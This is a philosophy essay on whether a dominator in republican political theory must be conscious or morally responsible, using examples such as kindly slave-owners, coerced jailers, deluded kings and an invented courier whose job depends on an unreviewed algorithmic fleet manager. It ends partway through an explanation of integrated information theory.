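# Whether a dominator must be conscious or morally responsible

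## What republicans mean by domination, and what might be required of a dominator

In political philosophy, domination means subjection to another's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not its holder ever uses it. The idea is central to republicanism, which holds that a person with a master is unfree even if the master never interferes. This tradition runs from ancient Rome through seventeenth-century England to the American and French revolutions and has no connection with the modern party of that name. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it in the late twentieth century.

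The dominator is whoever or whatever holds the power. The usual examples are slave-owners, tyrants and husbands under patriarchal law. All of them think, feel and are morally responsible for what they do, so these examples do not show which of those features a dominator needs. The question has become more pressing now that software does some of a boss's work. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) cites Yanis Varoufakis on "algo-bosses", algorithms that set workloads and cut the hours of workers who fall short, usually with no way for the workers to contest the result.

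### The kindly slave-owner

Republicans often explain domination with the example of a slave whose owner is kind. In Simpson's (2017) *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a benevolent owner lets her slave live as he pleases, but he can do so only with her permission. As Blunt (2015) notes in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, an owner may leave a slave alone out of kindness or sloth, and the slave remains liable to interference either way.

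Suppose a slave's owner gives no order in forty years. If freedom is the absence of interference, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, it is hard to say what the slave lacks. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) replies that open doors are worth little if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his discretion. Pettit calls this power standby control, and anyone who walks through a door does so because the doorkeeper allows it.

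Standby control also affects how people behave. The slave would be wise to flatter his owner, guess at her moods and drop any request that might annoy her, and Simpson reports Pettit's view that a person who needs to ingratiate himself in this way is not free. Pettit sees the same relationship today between a worker and an employer who may fire at will, and between a wife and a husband who has powers by law or custom that she lacks. In an interview for Prospect's *Just freedom*, he said that a free person does not live under someone else's power, even if that person is very nice.

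### From arbitrary to uncontrolled power

In this literature, interference means removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of the options a person is choosing among. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the three forms with a bicycle. Wrecking it removes the option of riding it, slashing a tyre replaces that option with the worse one of riding after a repair, and convincing a gullible owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents it. A penalty also replaces an option, since Pettit treats doing something and being penalised for it as a different option from simply doing it. Pettit requires interference to be more or less intentional, so accidents do not count. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) gives the example of a passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro.

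In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined one party as dominating another to the extent that it has (1) the capacity to interfere, (2) on an arbitrary basis, (3) in certain choices open to the other. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) treats this as the seminal definition. Under the first condition, a party can dominate without ever interfering, but its capacity to interfere must be more or less ready for use. A villain who left his gun at home has only a potential capacity. The third condition, together with "to the extent that", allows domination to come in degrees and to affect only some areas of a person's life.

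The word "arbitrary" caused more trouble, because in ordinary English arbitrary power is power without rules or good reasons behind it, and a kindly owner may have excellent reasons for everything she does. Pettit meant power that the people under it do not control, and he had adopted that wording by *On the People's Terms* (2012). As Simpson explains it, power is controlled only if its holder can exercise it solely on terms that the person under it imposes. In *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, Moen (2023) restates the idea more plainly as the requirement that other people be unable to interfere just as they please.

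An example Simpson takes from Pettit shows the difference control makes. A man who wants to drink less gives the key to his drinks cabinet to a friend, who promises to return it only at a day's notice. When she refuses him the key tonight, she interferes with his choice on his own terms and does not dominate him. If she kept the key for the same twenty-four hours out of her own concern for his health, she would dominate him, even though an onlooker could not tell the two refusals apart.

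The dominator's good character is therefore no safeguard. Someone who believes interference is wrong may still come to prefer it, from weakness or malice, so Pettit holds that only an external check can contain domination. Simpson notes that Pettit makes one exception, for an inner obstacle that is disabling in the way a phobia is. Such obstacles are rare in humans but may matter more in machines, whose makers can build them in, though the makers can often remove them too.

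Pettit's recent work keeps the same structure. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts from the domination a person may suffer in particular choices and uses it to explain the domination of the person. In the 2024 chapter, he says that a person is dominated in a choice just to the extent that another agent can interfere with little difficulty or danger. This ability can vary, he says, in ways that include how long it lasts, how difficult or risky it is to use, and how agreeable the other agent finds interfering.

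### Why the weather does not dominate

Most republicans deny that floods or illnesses can dominate anyone, even when they destroy more options than any slave-owner could or last longer than a tyranny. Frank Lovett, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes as representative on this point, restricts domination to agents, meaning things with a general ability to act intentionally on their beliefs and desires.

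One argument for the restriction concerns the kind of complaint that domination is. People are vulnerable to storms and disease however others treat them, whereas a complaint of domination is always, on this view, a complaint against other people. (A government that let the flood defences rot may deserve such a complaint. The river does not.)

Pettit bases his argument on the notion of control. Thomas Hobbes thought that any external obstacle, including a natural one, takes away the freedom of a choice. Pettit answers that natural obstacles matter in a different way, because they determine whether a person has the choice at all. Someone too ill to travel does not have that choice, so the question of whether they are free in making it does not yet arise. A choice is properly unfree when an agent can hinder it at will, and a river has no will. People who live beside a river do not have its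 permission when it stays within its banks, and they gain nothing by trying to please it.

The restriction also avoids the conclusion that domination is everywhere, which would make complaining about it pointless. Any class of students could throw their professor out of the room if all of them decided to, and Keith Dowding has pointed out that some possible coalition could always stop anyone from doing anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and Christian List reply that a mere collection of people does not dominate, because it has no organised goals and judgements on which to act together. An organisation that has them is a group agent and can dominate.

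Simpson is not convinced, and imagines three benevolent masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave. None of them can interfere alone, and together they do not form a group agent. Yet the slave can do as he likes only because they jointly allow it, and he would be sensible to stay on good terms with them. If Simpson is right, domination does not require a single agent who holds the power, although his case still depends on what several people might come to want. Some theorists drop even that condition and attribute "structural domination" to laws, norms or markets, with no particular agent as dominator.

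### Four requirements that are easy to confuse

If a dominator has to be an agent, the next question is how much agency it needs. *Up Close and Personal*, a paper on domination at work, takes two of Pettit's conditions from his 2012 book. The first is that the dominator must be able to choose whether to interfere. A man whom a kidnapper forces at gunpoint to guard a prisoner does not dominate the prisoner, because it is the kidnapper's will that keeps the prisoner there. The second is that the dominator must have the "cognitive resources" for interference, which include some knowledge of whom its actions affect and how. This condition is loose, since Pettit wants to count the distant owners of a large corporation as dominators, and they may know their workers only as numbers on a page.

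Gädeke reports a further condition, that the dominator must be aware of its power over the person it dominates. Under this condition, a park visitor who doesn't know there is a gun in his bag dominates nobody there.

"Choose", "know" and "aware" can be read in a thin sense, which describes how information and goals produce behaviour, or in a rich sense, which also requires experience or moral responsibility. A slave-owner chooses, knows and is aware in both senses, so the older examples never forced a choice between them. A machine may do so only in the thin sense, so it helps to separate four requirements.

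A functional will consists of states that produce behaviour in the way beliefs, goals and choices do, whether or not the thing that has them feels anything. A chess program arguably has one, limited to chess. It represents the position, ranks the available moves by how well they serve the aim of winning, and plays the one it ranks highest. But hardly anyone thinks it is phenomenally conscious, meaning that it has experiences and there is something it is like to be the program.

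A newborn baby is very probably conscious in this sense, since it seems to feel hunger and pain. But it would be absurd to demand that the baby justify its crying. It is not fit to be held responsible, because it lacks the general capacities that make blame and demands for reasons appropriate. The main one is answerability, the capacity to understand a request for one's reasons, give them, and change course in response to objections.

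An agent can be fit to be held responsible without being blameworthy, because fitness is a lasting feature of the agent, while blameworthiness attaches to a particular act or omission. For example, the law may give a husband power over his wife that he has never used, and he may have campaigned for years to have the law repealed. He is as fit to be held responsible as anyone, but he deserves no blame for holding that power. Pettit allows that a master-figure may wish he did not have his power, but still counts the person under it as unfree. On his account, then, a dominator need not be to blame for holding the power.

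A person can also remain blameworthy after losing the capacities that first made blame appropriate. If a man poisoned a well last year and has since fallen into an irreversible coma, he still deserves blame for the poisoning. But he no longer has a functional will, since he cannot form a goal or answer a question, and he dominates no one.

### An invented example: the courier's account

The following case is invented. A courier earns her living through a delivery company's app. Suspension of her account would put her out of work, she has no comparable job to go to, and the company offers no appeal. So far nobody has suspended her. The versions differ only in where a suspension would come from:

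(a) A human manager can suspend the account at will.

(b) A fixed rule, which the company wrote, suspends any courier who makes three late deliveries in a week.

(c) The company has put the fleet under the control of a learning system, software that adjusts its own behaviour based on results. The system decides on suspensions, and no one reviews or can predict its choices.

In each version, a suspension would remove the option of working. The possibility of suspension may already replace other options, so that "turn down the long trip" becomes "turn down the long trip and perhaps lose the account".

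Version (a) is the easiest. The manager dominates the courier, as an employer who can fire at will dominates a worker. The company's owners may also dominate the courier, since *Up Close and Personal* points out that a worker can be dominated both by the owners, who make the large decisions, and by a manager with discretion of her own. If the manager had no discretion and only carried out suspensions the owners ordered, she would be closer to the jailer at gunpoint. As the case stands, she has a functional will, is conscious and is fit to be held responsible. Whether she deserves blame depends on facts the example leaves open.

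In version (b) the rule itself is not a plausible dominator. It has no goals, does not deliberate, and would suspend even a courier the company wanted to keep. Republicans disagree about whether the company dominates the courier. In 2010 Lovett argued that power is no longer arbitrary once effective and commonly known rules reliably constrain it, even if the powerful wrote those rules for their own benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that apartheid might in principle have ceased to be domination on those terms, while remaining oppressive. Blunt says most republicans side with Pettit, who also requires that something force the powerful to track the interests of the people under them. By that standard the company dominates the courier, who has no say over the rule. Lovett's standard gives a different answer only if something outside the company holds it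 to the rule. A company that can rewrite the rule overnight, or waive it for its favourites, has much the same power as the manager in version (a).

To the courier, version (c) looks much like version (a). She may lose her account tomorrow or never, and she has reason to study whatever the system seems to reward, but she controls none of it. Existing work suggests different answers about who, if anyone, dominates her. Hamilton summarises a 2022 argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no wills or intentions and so cannot be dominating agents. Sparks and Jayaram add that an algorithm may still transmit its creators' will, so a bank that lends by algorithm must be open to influence from the citizens it serves. No such influence exists in the courier's case. But a system whose choices nobody can predict transmits its makers' will only in broad terms. The company wanted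 an efficient fleet and may never have heard of this courier. It can presumably switch the system off, which gives it a kind of standby power, but it neither makes nor reviews the decision her living depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, offers algo-bosses as a possible case of mastery with no agent as master.

There are four competing views about version (c). The first is that a dominator must be morally responsible, so a system that is not fit to be held responsible cannot dominate the courier. The second is that a dominator must be conscious, so the answer depends on whether the system has experiences. The third, more permissive view is that a functional will is enough, so the system dominates the courier if its internal states function as beliefs and goals. The fourth is that either the people who built the system, own it or put it in charge dominate the courier,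 or no one does.

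## The view that a dominator must be morally responsible

If a dominator must be morally responsible, the learning system that can suspend the courier's account does not dominate her, since nobody can sensibly blame it or expect it to justify itself. She may still have a complaint against the company, but the system itself would only be a danger she lives with, like a river that might flood. This view has support in republican theory and in an older debate about what makes people unfree.

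### Intention and negligence

Pettit builds something close to responsibility into his definition of interference. In *Republicanism*, interference must be intentional, or at least conduct that someone could sensibly call negligent. Happening to compete with a person for scarce goods is not interference. Pettit argues that a theory that counted unintended obstruction as interference would lose the important distinction between protecting people from chance or scarcity and protecting them from what others may try to do to them.

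Domination is a capacity to interfere. If interference covers only what someone does intentionally or negligently, a dominator seemingly must be capable of negligence. Only some things are. A landlord who never services the gas boiler is negligent because he could and should have known better, but a dog that knocks over a lamp is not.

Intention alone satisfies Pettit's definition, and intention does not require responsibility, which weakens the argument. A four-year-old who hides his sister's shoes to keep her at home acts intentionally. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) lists three conditions for holding someone responsible: control over the action, an intention to perform it, and knowledge of its effects, including whether it will cause harm. He says a child can act freely and intentionally without being responsible, because the child does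 not fully understand harm.

Pettit may also have tightened his definition later. Horder (2021), in *Criminal Law and Republican Liberty*, reads a 2002 essay by Pettit as limiting domination to what people do intentionally. On this reading, an injury caused by another person's gross negligence is an accident rather than domination. Horder thinks this is too narrow. A man who gets his way because people fear his ferocious looks would not dominate them unless he used his looks for that purpose. Nor would an upper class dominate people who defer to it only because they believe themselves inferior. Horder asks whether a political theory should give equal weight to every unjustified and avoidable threat to people's autonomy that comes from the power of others. Whatever the answer, the tighter definition does not help the responsibility view, because it drops negligence, which presupposed responsibility,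 and keeps intention, which a four-year-old is capable of.

### Miller's locked doors

A more direct argument comes from the literature on negative freedom, or freedom as the absence of obstacles. In *Constraints on freedom*, Miller (1983) proposed that an obstacle makes a person unfree only if someone else is morally responsible for it. He wanted to distinguish being unfree to do something from merely being unable to do it. Kristjánsson developed Miller's proposal into what he calls the "responsibility view" in *Social Freedom* (1996).

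*On Freedom and Constraints* (Brookes 2025) sets out in full Miller's examples of a man shut in a room. If a colleague knows the man is inside and closes the door to confine him, the man is unfree to leave. If the wind blows the door shut and nobody is around, he is only unable to leave. If a colleague closes the door without checking the room, the man is unfree, because the colleague was negligent. But if the colleague checks and misses the man because he has hidden in a cupboard, closing the door does not make him unfree, because the colleague has done everything anyone could reasonably expect.

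Omissions can also make someone unfree. Suppose the wind shuts the door, and it is the colleague's job to check the rooms at seven. If the colleague skips the check to run a private errand, Miller counts the man inside as unfree. But a busy passer-by who ignores the man's call for help at half past six does not make him unfree, because checking the rooms is not the passer-by's job.

In Miller's sense, a person who is responsible for an obstacle is liable to blame if he cannot justify it, but he may have a complete justification and so not be to blame. A prison officer who locks a murderer in a cell, for instance, makes the murderer unfree but can justify doing so. Kristjánsson's test for responsibility, as Brookes reports it, is whether it is appropriate to ask a person to justify leaving an obstacle in place. It is appropriate when there is a minimally plausible reason to expect a normal,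 reasonable person to have removed the obstacle, even if other reasons easily outweigh that one.

Some philosophers want a stricter test. Patrick Day imagines an employer who locks up for the night without realising that his secretary is still at her desk. She forgives him the next morning, but she would have been furious if he had locked her in on purpose, and Day thinks that only then would he have violated her liberty. Miller replies that people may be angrier with incompetent legislators who failed to foresee a law's effects than with misguided ones who acted from conviction. Matthew Kramer adds that someone who locks a room to trap one person may unknowingly trap a second. On Day's view, only the first would be unfree. Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, defends the responsibility view by appealing to respect. He agrees with Berlin that intentional restrictions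 are disrespectful because they show ill will, but he argues that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too.

Kramer and Felix Oppenheim want a looser test, on which an obstacle makes someone unfree if a human action caused it. Oppenheim therefore counts the man in the cupboard as unfree because his colleague shut the door on him, no matter how careful the colleague was. Miller answers with a case in which someone throws away an apple seed, it grows into a tree, and years later the tree causes a rockfall that traps a stranger in a cave. Miller finds it ludicrous to say that the person who threw the seed made the stranger unfree. Kramer accepts that the person did. He would first settle whether someone is unfree and only then ask whether anyone was to blame and what to do about it.

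Both sides have to accept something awkward, but the apple seed example does not help Miller's case about domination. The person who threw the seed never had a power over the stranger that she could use or withhold as she liked. A theory that requires a dominator to have a will therefore excludes her without also requiring moral responsibility.

Miller's cases also concern obstacles that exist, whereas domination concerns obstacles that someone could create. The kindly slave-owner has not shut any doors. To apply the responsibility view to him, one has to say that he would be responsible if he shut one. That claim is about his capacities and does not imply that he has done anything wrong.

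### Domination as a ground for resentment

The most persuasive argument for the responsibility view starts from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that dominated people typically have cause for indignation and resentment. Resentment, unlike fear or dislike, responds to the will that another person shows, as Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment*. Khoury also holds that resentment and gratitude respond to the quality of a person's will. He counts the beliefs the person ought to have had as part of that quality, so a careless person can deserve resentment as well as a malicious one.

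If domination gives its victim cause to resent the dominator, then the dominator must be something a person can appropriately resent. It is not appropriate to resent a river or a newborn baby, so on this argument neither can dominate anyone. The argument does not depend on the wording of any definition of domination, and it offers an explanation of why living under a master differs from having bad luck.

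The argument from resentment has gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that domination "typically" gives cause for resentment, which leaves room for exceptions. It also says that the resentment may be against institutions that dominate or make domination possible. For example, someone living under a mad king might reasonably resent the people who let him stay in power.

Khoury thinks that people are responsible only for the quality of their will, never for the consequences of their actions, and this raises a further difficulty. An owner's power over a slave depends on what the law allows, so it can remain the same even when the owner's will is blameless. If resentment responds only to will, a slave may have nothing to resent in a kindly owner who is still their master.

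### A master who is not to blame

The strong version of the responsibility view requires the dominator to be blameworthy. Miller's own position is weaker, but the two are easy to confuse because people often use "responsible" to mean "to blame". Brookes, following Kristjánsson, notes that Oppenheim seems to have confused them when he criticised Miller.

Suppose the kindly slave-owner inherited his slaves when he was ten and has never given them an order, and the law forbids him to free them. His slaves still have a master, although it is hard to blame him for anything, since he did not seek his position, cannot give it up and has done no harm in it.

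A defender of the strong version might say that the slaveholder ought to campaign against the ban on freeing slaves, but if the campaign fails, his slaves remain as much in his power as before. Blame and domination can even move in opposite directions. If the legislature repeals the ban, he becomes blameworthy for keeping his slaves, although they now have a better chance of getting free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that even a man who works against patriarchy can hold power over women unjustly, since that power depends on what he could do and not on what he wants.

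The strong version would also imply that good character could end domination, since an owner would stop dominating by becoming blameless. Pettit rejects this because he thinks only an external check can end domination. Simpson argues that Pettit therefore cannot consistently give civic virtue the importance it had for earlier republicans.

A more careful defender might say that the owner would be to blame if he interfered. This suits a theory about what powerful people could do, and it is true of most owners, but it gives the wrong answer when the owner would have an excuse. Suppose that a Roman slave-owner has never met anyone with doubts about slavery, and that his ignorance excuses him when he flogs a slave. On this view, he does not dominate the slave, because he lives in a society where nobody questions slavery. Republicans could hardly accept this, given that the word "domination" comes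 from *dominus*, the Latin for a master.

### The jailer at gunpoint

A jailer whom a kidnapper forces at gunpoint to guard a prisoner does not dominate her. *Up Close and Personal* attributes this to his lack of any real choice. He also deserves no blame for guarding her, so the case can look like evidence that domination requires blame, but changing its details shows that choice and blame are separate requirements.

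Suppose the kidnapper goes home at night, after threatening the jailer with death if the prisoner escapes. The jailer decides whether she gets a blanket, a second meal or ten minutes without handcuffs. Nobody would blame him for being there, and he may be as kind to her as he dares. But she has to ask him for the blanket, and he could refuse. He dominates her in these small matters, though he is not to blame for anything.

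Now suppose that the jailer helped plan the kidnapping, then lost his nerve, and is standing guard only because another gang member has a gun at his back and dictates everything he does. He is partly to blame for the prisoner's captivity, but he does not dominate her, because he can neither release her nor treat her any better or worse, and she would gain nothing by winning him over.

The two requirements, choice and blameworthiness, usually go together because coercion tends to remove both. Courtenage, for example, says that a coerced person lacks control over the action and is therefore not responsible for it. But arguments about the two need different evidence. *Up Close and Personal* discusses critics who think that market pressure leaves bosses too little choice to count as dominators. Showing that bosses are greedy would not answer these critics. A reply would have to show that a boss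 could treat workers differently and stay in business.

Both jailers are also fit to be held responsible, since either could explain himself in court, but this does not give the second jailer any power over the prisoner.

### An insane king, an infant king and a psychopathic husband

The weak version of the responsibility view requires only that the dominator be fit to be held responsible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* treats as having certain powers and capacities. The kindly owner and the Roman both have them, so the weak version avoids the problems of the strong one. It has to be tested on rulers who lack those capacities.

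Suppose a king is convinced that his cooks are trying to poison him, and his guards arrest anyone he names. Nobody can reason him out of the delusion, and it would be unfair to blame him for acting on it. On the weak version, he does not dominate the cooks.

A defender of this view can say that the court dominates the cooks. If the chancellor can quietly cancel an arrest, the cooks are safe only as long as he chooses to protect them, and the king is more like a loaded gun that the court has left out. This is a good answer for any court that can control its king. But each guard may obey because he expects the others to arrest him if he refuses. In that case, no courtier can stop an arrest, and the guards have no shared plan that would make them a group agent, so the cooks' safety depends on what the king wants.

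The defender may then call the king a hazard, like an outbreak of plague. But the cooks can humour the king, as they could not humour a plague. They taste every dish in front of him and keep away from the window where he thinks the poisoners signal to each other. Pettit expects people to behave this way when they depend on someone else's will. "Hazard" would suit a king so disturbed that his orders followed no pattern, because the cooks could then do nothing to make an arrest less likely. Neither king is fit to be held responsible, so responsibility cannot explain why the word suits only one of them.

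A reasonable reply is that people humour guard dogs too, yet a postman who brings biscuits for one is not under its domination. The weak version explains this by saying that a dog is not responsible for what it does. Another explanation is that the dog has no idea what the postman is choosing between and cannot set out to take one of his options away, whereas the king knows which cook he wants to imprison. So the dog example shows that a dominator needs more than moods that people have to manage, but it leaves open whether the further requirement is responsibility.

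An infant monarch usually has a regent, who is then the dominator. But suppose the infant has real power because the law requires the court to dismiss any servant he screams at. The servants then have good reason to keep him happy. But the baby does not choose between dismissing a servant and keeping her, and he does not know that she has a job to lose. He therefore fails Pettit's requirements of voluntary choice and cognitive resources, whether or not responsibility is also required. "Hazard" does seem the right word here, but someone who rejects the responsibility view can use it too.

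The case becomes harder for the weak version if the king is six. He knows that his nurse will go to the cells if he says "lock her up", and he tends to say it when she brings him soup. He is not responsible by Courtenage's conditions, because he does not really understand what a month in a cell would do to her. But the nurse is in much the same position as an adult tyrant's servant. She watches his moods, praises his drawings and stops serving soup. If no regent can overrule him, it is hard to say who dominates her other than the king.

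The weak version could include the boy among dominators by lowering the standard of fitness, since six-year-olds can give reasons and sometimes listen to them. But if he dominates his nurse despite being unfit, then the learning system's unfitness doesn't show that it fails to dominate the courier. The system might still fail to dominate her for some other reason, such as having no experiences.

The psychopathic husband is different again, because he understands very well what he is doing. Suppose the law gives him control over his wife's money and movements. He plans how to use it, but her suffering never strikes him as a reason to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is morally responsible. Some think that being unable to grasp moral reasons exempts him, while others think that his contempt for her is enough to make resentment appropriate. He can understand a request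 for his reasons and answer it, but he can change course in response to an objection only if it comes with a threat.

A defender of this view can say that fitness to be held responsible comes in degrees, and that a husband without a working conscience has enough of it to dominate his wife. This is plausible. But if less fitness means less domination, his wife is less dominated than a neighbour whose husband has the same legal powers and a working conscience. That seems backwards, since the neighbour can at least appeal to her husband's conscience.

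The defender could instead set a threshold above which anyone counts as fully capable of domination. But if a psychiatrist examined the husband after twenty years of marriage and found that he fell just below it, the view would imply that he had been a hazard to his wife and not a dominator, even though she would have had to live the same way if he had been above the threshold.

Someone who accepts this result can still say, correctly, that the state wronged the first wife by giving such a man those powers. But the state wronged the neighbour in the same way, and the neighbour also has a complaint about her husband's power over her. The defender needs to explain why the first wife has no such complaint. The best explanation available is that she cannot properly resent a man who is incapable of moral understanding. This works only if a complaint of domination has to involve resentment of the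 dominator, but she could complain simply that he has this power and that somebody ought to take it away.

### Pettit's account of the free agent

In *A Theory of Freedom* (2001), Pettit argues that a person is free to the extent that he or she is fit to be held responsible. A free agent, in his view, needs what he calls discursive control. Its personal side is the ability to reason with other people and act on the result. Its social side is having relationships in which others try to influence one by giving reasons, without using threats or force. He does not think it is enough to act on rational beliefs and desires, or to have the desires one wants to have.

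Elsewhere, as Courtenage summarises, Pettit sets three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a choice in which it could do good or harm, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. Pettit applies these conditions to group agents as well as to individuals.

The social side of discursive control connects this account with republicanism. A wife may reason well, but if her husband can overrule her whenever he likes, her reasons affect what happens only when he allows it. The 2001 account therefore helps to explain what a person loses under domination. It was not meant to list the conditions someone must meet to be a dominator, and using it that way causes problems.

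Many dominators have masters of their own, which is a problem for this view. A plantation owner might put one slave in charge of the others and let him whip them as he sees fit. The owner can overrule or whip this man, who therefore lacks the social side of discursive control and is not a free agent in Pettit's full sense. Yet he clearly dominates the slaves under him, so a dominator needs at most the personal side of discursive control.

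One argument that a dominator must be morally responsible is that only someone who can listen to reasons can refuse to. A husband who is able to take his wife's objections seriously, but is free to ignore them, denies her something he could give. The deluded king cannot give his cooks a fair hearing, so he does not deny them one in the same sense. This may be a difference in how the two men treat the people in their power. But the king's incapacity does not make his cooks any freer, because their objections still cannot save them from the dungeon.

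## The view that a dominator must be conscious

It is doubtful whether the deluded king, the six-year-old king and the psychopathic husband are morally responsible, but all three are plainly conscious. The first fears his cooks, the second hates soup and the third enjoys getting his way. Perhaps this is why it seems wrong to call any of them a hazard rather than a dominator. If so, the learning system dominates the courier only if it has experiences, no matter how closely her life resembles that of someone who is dominated.

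### At someone's pleasure

In British constitutional law, some officials serve "at the pleasure" of the Crown, which may dismiss them whenever it likes. The phrase also fits the republican picture of a slave who has to keep his owner pleased. If nothing pleases or displeases the learning system, the courier does not depend on anyone's pleasure, and she studies what the system rewards as a farmer studies the soil.

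The argument's premises are that domination is subjection to a will, that a will involves wanting some things more than others, and that only something that can feel can want anything. It follows that something that feels nothing cannot dominate. Most republicans would probably grant the first two premises, so the dispute is about the third.

That premise could mean that a desire consists at least partly in a tendency to feel certain things. Or it could mean that desires themselves need not involve feeling, but that only a conscious subject can have them. It cannot mean that a desire exists only while someone is feeling it, because a slave would then be free whenever his owner was in a dreamless sleep.

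### Desires that have to be felt

In *Artificial Persons* (2026), Howells-Whitaker and Lazar distinguish two theories that treat a desire as a set of dispositions. On the first, which they attribute to Galen Strawson and perhaps John Stuart Mill, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. On the second, which they find in Michael Smith and Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. The six-year-old king wants his soup gone on both theories, because he is glad to see it go and will have someone arrested to get rid of it. The fleet system wants faster deliveries only on the second.

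Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, makes two objections to tying desire to feeling. The first is an example in which Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. There is nothing it is like for her to want it, and she need not feel anything about her further aim of sharing what she knows. The second is that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire, because causes are separate from their effects. This works against the view that a desire simply is a pleasure, but it is weaker against the view that a desire is a tendency to feel pleasure, since a tendency is already distinct from the feeling it leads to.

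A depressed slave-owner causes more trouble for that theory. Suppose that nothing pleases or disappoints him any more, but he still gets up at five, gives his orders and has latecomers whipped. If wanting is a tendency to feel pleasure, he no longer wants his slaves to be punctual. It would follow that they stopped having a master at some point during his illness, which seems implausible.

A defender could say that the owner's remaining desires are not real ones. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* describes such a distinction in the theory of welfare. Some philosophers think a life goes well when the person's desires are satisfied, but they count only "genuine" desires in order to exclude certain compulsions. Genuine desires might require feeling even if desires in general do not. However, the distinction is meant to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it,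 and a slave's position does not depend on what is good for his owner. An urge to have the floors scrubbed twice a day may do nothing for the owner's happiness, but as long as he could resist it and doesn't, the slaves are scrubbing because of his will.

In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit also separates preferences from welfare. He grants for the sake of argument that an AI system without consciousness might have preferences, but denies that it could fare well or badly. If he is right, the courier could be at the mercy of a system that has preferences but that nobody can benefit or harm. That would hardly improve her position, since she could not threaten or bribe it.

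Some reasons to doubt that present AI systems want anything do not depend on consciousness. *Desire homuncularism* quotes Keith Frankish's description of such systems as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they are good at representing the world but poor at wanting anything in it. On this account, they may lack the many small kinds of caring, built up from below, that living things have. But such caring is a pattern of functioning, which a non-biological system could in principle have.

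### Whether a zombie could be a master

Semler's example does not refute the other form of the view, that only a conscious subject can have desires, because Thea is conscious even if she feels nothing about the marker. Semler's example about belief has the same limitation. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country without any experience of believing it, but she has experiences of other things. Semler answers that none of the most popular theories of belief seems to require consciousness. Some philosophers nevertheless think that a being with no experiences at all could not believe anything.

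Philosophers usually discuss the matter by imagining zombies. Smithies defines a zombie as a creature just like a conscious one in every relevant physical, functional or behavioural respect, except that there is nothing it is like to be it. John Searle argued that a zombie could not think, because its inner states would not be about anything. In *The mental lives of zombies* (2012), Smithies rejects this argument on empirical grounds and offers another, based on rationality. People assess beliefs as reasonable or unreasonable. As Mărășoiu (2016) summarises the argument, a belief can be assessed this way only if the believer has access to it through introspection. In a later post, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Smithies says that a zombie's representations are not subject to norms of justification, so it cannot reason and has at best what he calls "z-liefs" rather than beliefs.

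Suppose the fleet system wrongly records that the courier was late on Tuesday. If the system is not conscious, then on Smithies's view it has no belief about her, and nobody could properly call it unreasonable. Smithies does accept unconscious mental representations, because the best current science relies on them. Raleigh, in *Book Symposium*, wonders whether the same consideration would support attributing rationality to zombies.

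Even if Smithies is right about belief, domination may not require belief in his sense. If the kindly slave-owner were a zombie, she would have z-liefs about her slave and, to extend the term, z-desires about what he should do. Flattery would make her more lenient, and insolence would make her reach for the whip. She could do to him everything that a conscious owner could, and he would have the same reasons to be careful around her. A defender of the consciousness view has to say that the slave would be mistaken in thinking he has a master.

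This view has some plausibility, because a relationship can depend on what the other party feels even when their conduct doesn't show it. If a man writes to a friend for twenty years and then discovers that a program composed every reply, he has lost something, however good the letters were. But he has lost a friend's affection, which consists partly in feeling. A slave lacks the ability to act without permission, whether or not his owner is conscious. The defender may do better to argue that domination also insults a person's status, and that only something with a point of view can look down on anyone.

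### The corporation argument

Zombies are imaginary, and people's intuitions about them may not be worth much. A similar argument uses companies, which exist:

1. Corporations dominate some of their workers.
2. Corporations are not phenomenally conscious.
3. So a dominator need not be phenomenally conscious.

Pettit and Christian List hold that group agents can dominate, and a company is a standard example of a group agent. The first premise applies to the company itself as well as to the people who own and run it. A warehouse worker may outlast three chief executives and a complete change of shareholders, and the company may still be able to dismiss her as easily as when she started.

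*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2018) gives a reason to think that the company's power is more than shorthand for the power of various people. Economists' best theories of how firms behave in markets treat firms as having beliefs and desires, in a functional sense that doesn't require feeling. List thinks we should accept the commitments of our best theories unless we have some reason not to. Someone who thinks economists could in principle make the same claims by referring only to individuals will reject the premise about economists' theories.

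List's paper mainly defends the second premise. He separates awareness from experience. A company can be aware of a scandal, in that it holds information about the scandal, can report it and acts on it. But it may not have experiences, meaning there may be nothing it is like to be the company. To address whether it does, he turns to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed with colleagues. On this theory, a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another, as measured by a quantity called Φ (phi).

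To calculate Φ, one divides the system into two parts, A and B. One then holds A's present state fixed, chooses B's at random, and measures how uncertain A's next state becomes. This uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(Y<sub>A</sub> | X<sub>A</sub>), where X<sub>A</sub> is A's present state and Y<sub>A</sub> its next one, and it measures how much A depends on B. One repeats this with the parts reversed and adds the two results. Φ is the sum for the division where the sum is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part.

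For example, Φ is zero for a row of switches that each flip themselves once a second, because no switch affects any other. If each switch instead copies the previous position of the switch before it, and the first switch copies the one at the end of the row, randomising half the row makes the other half harder to predict, so Φ is above zero.

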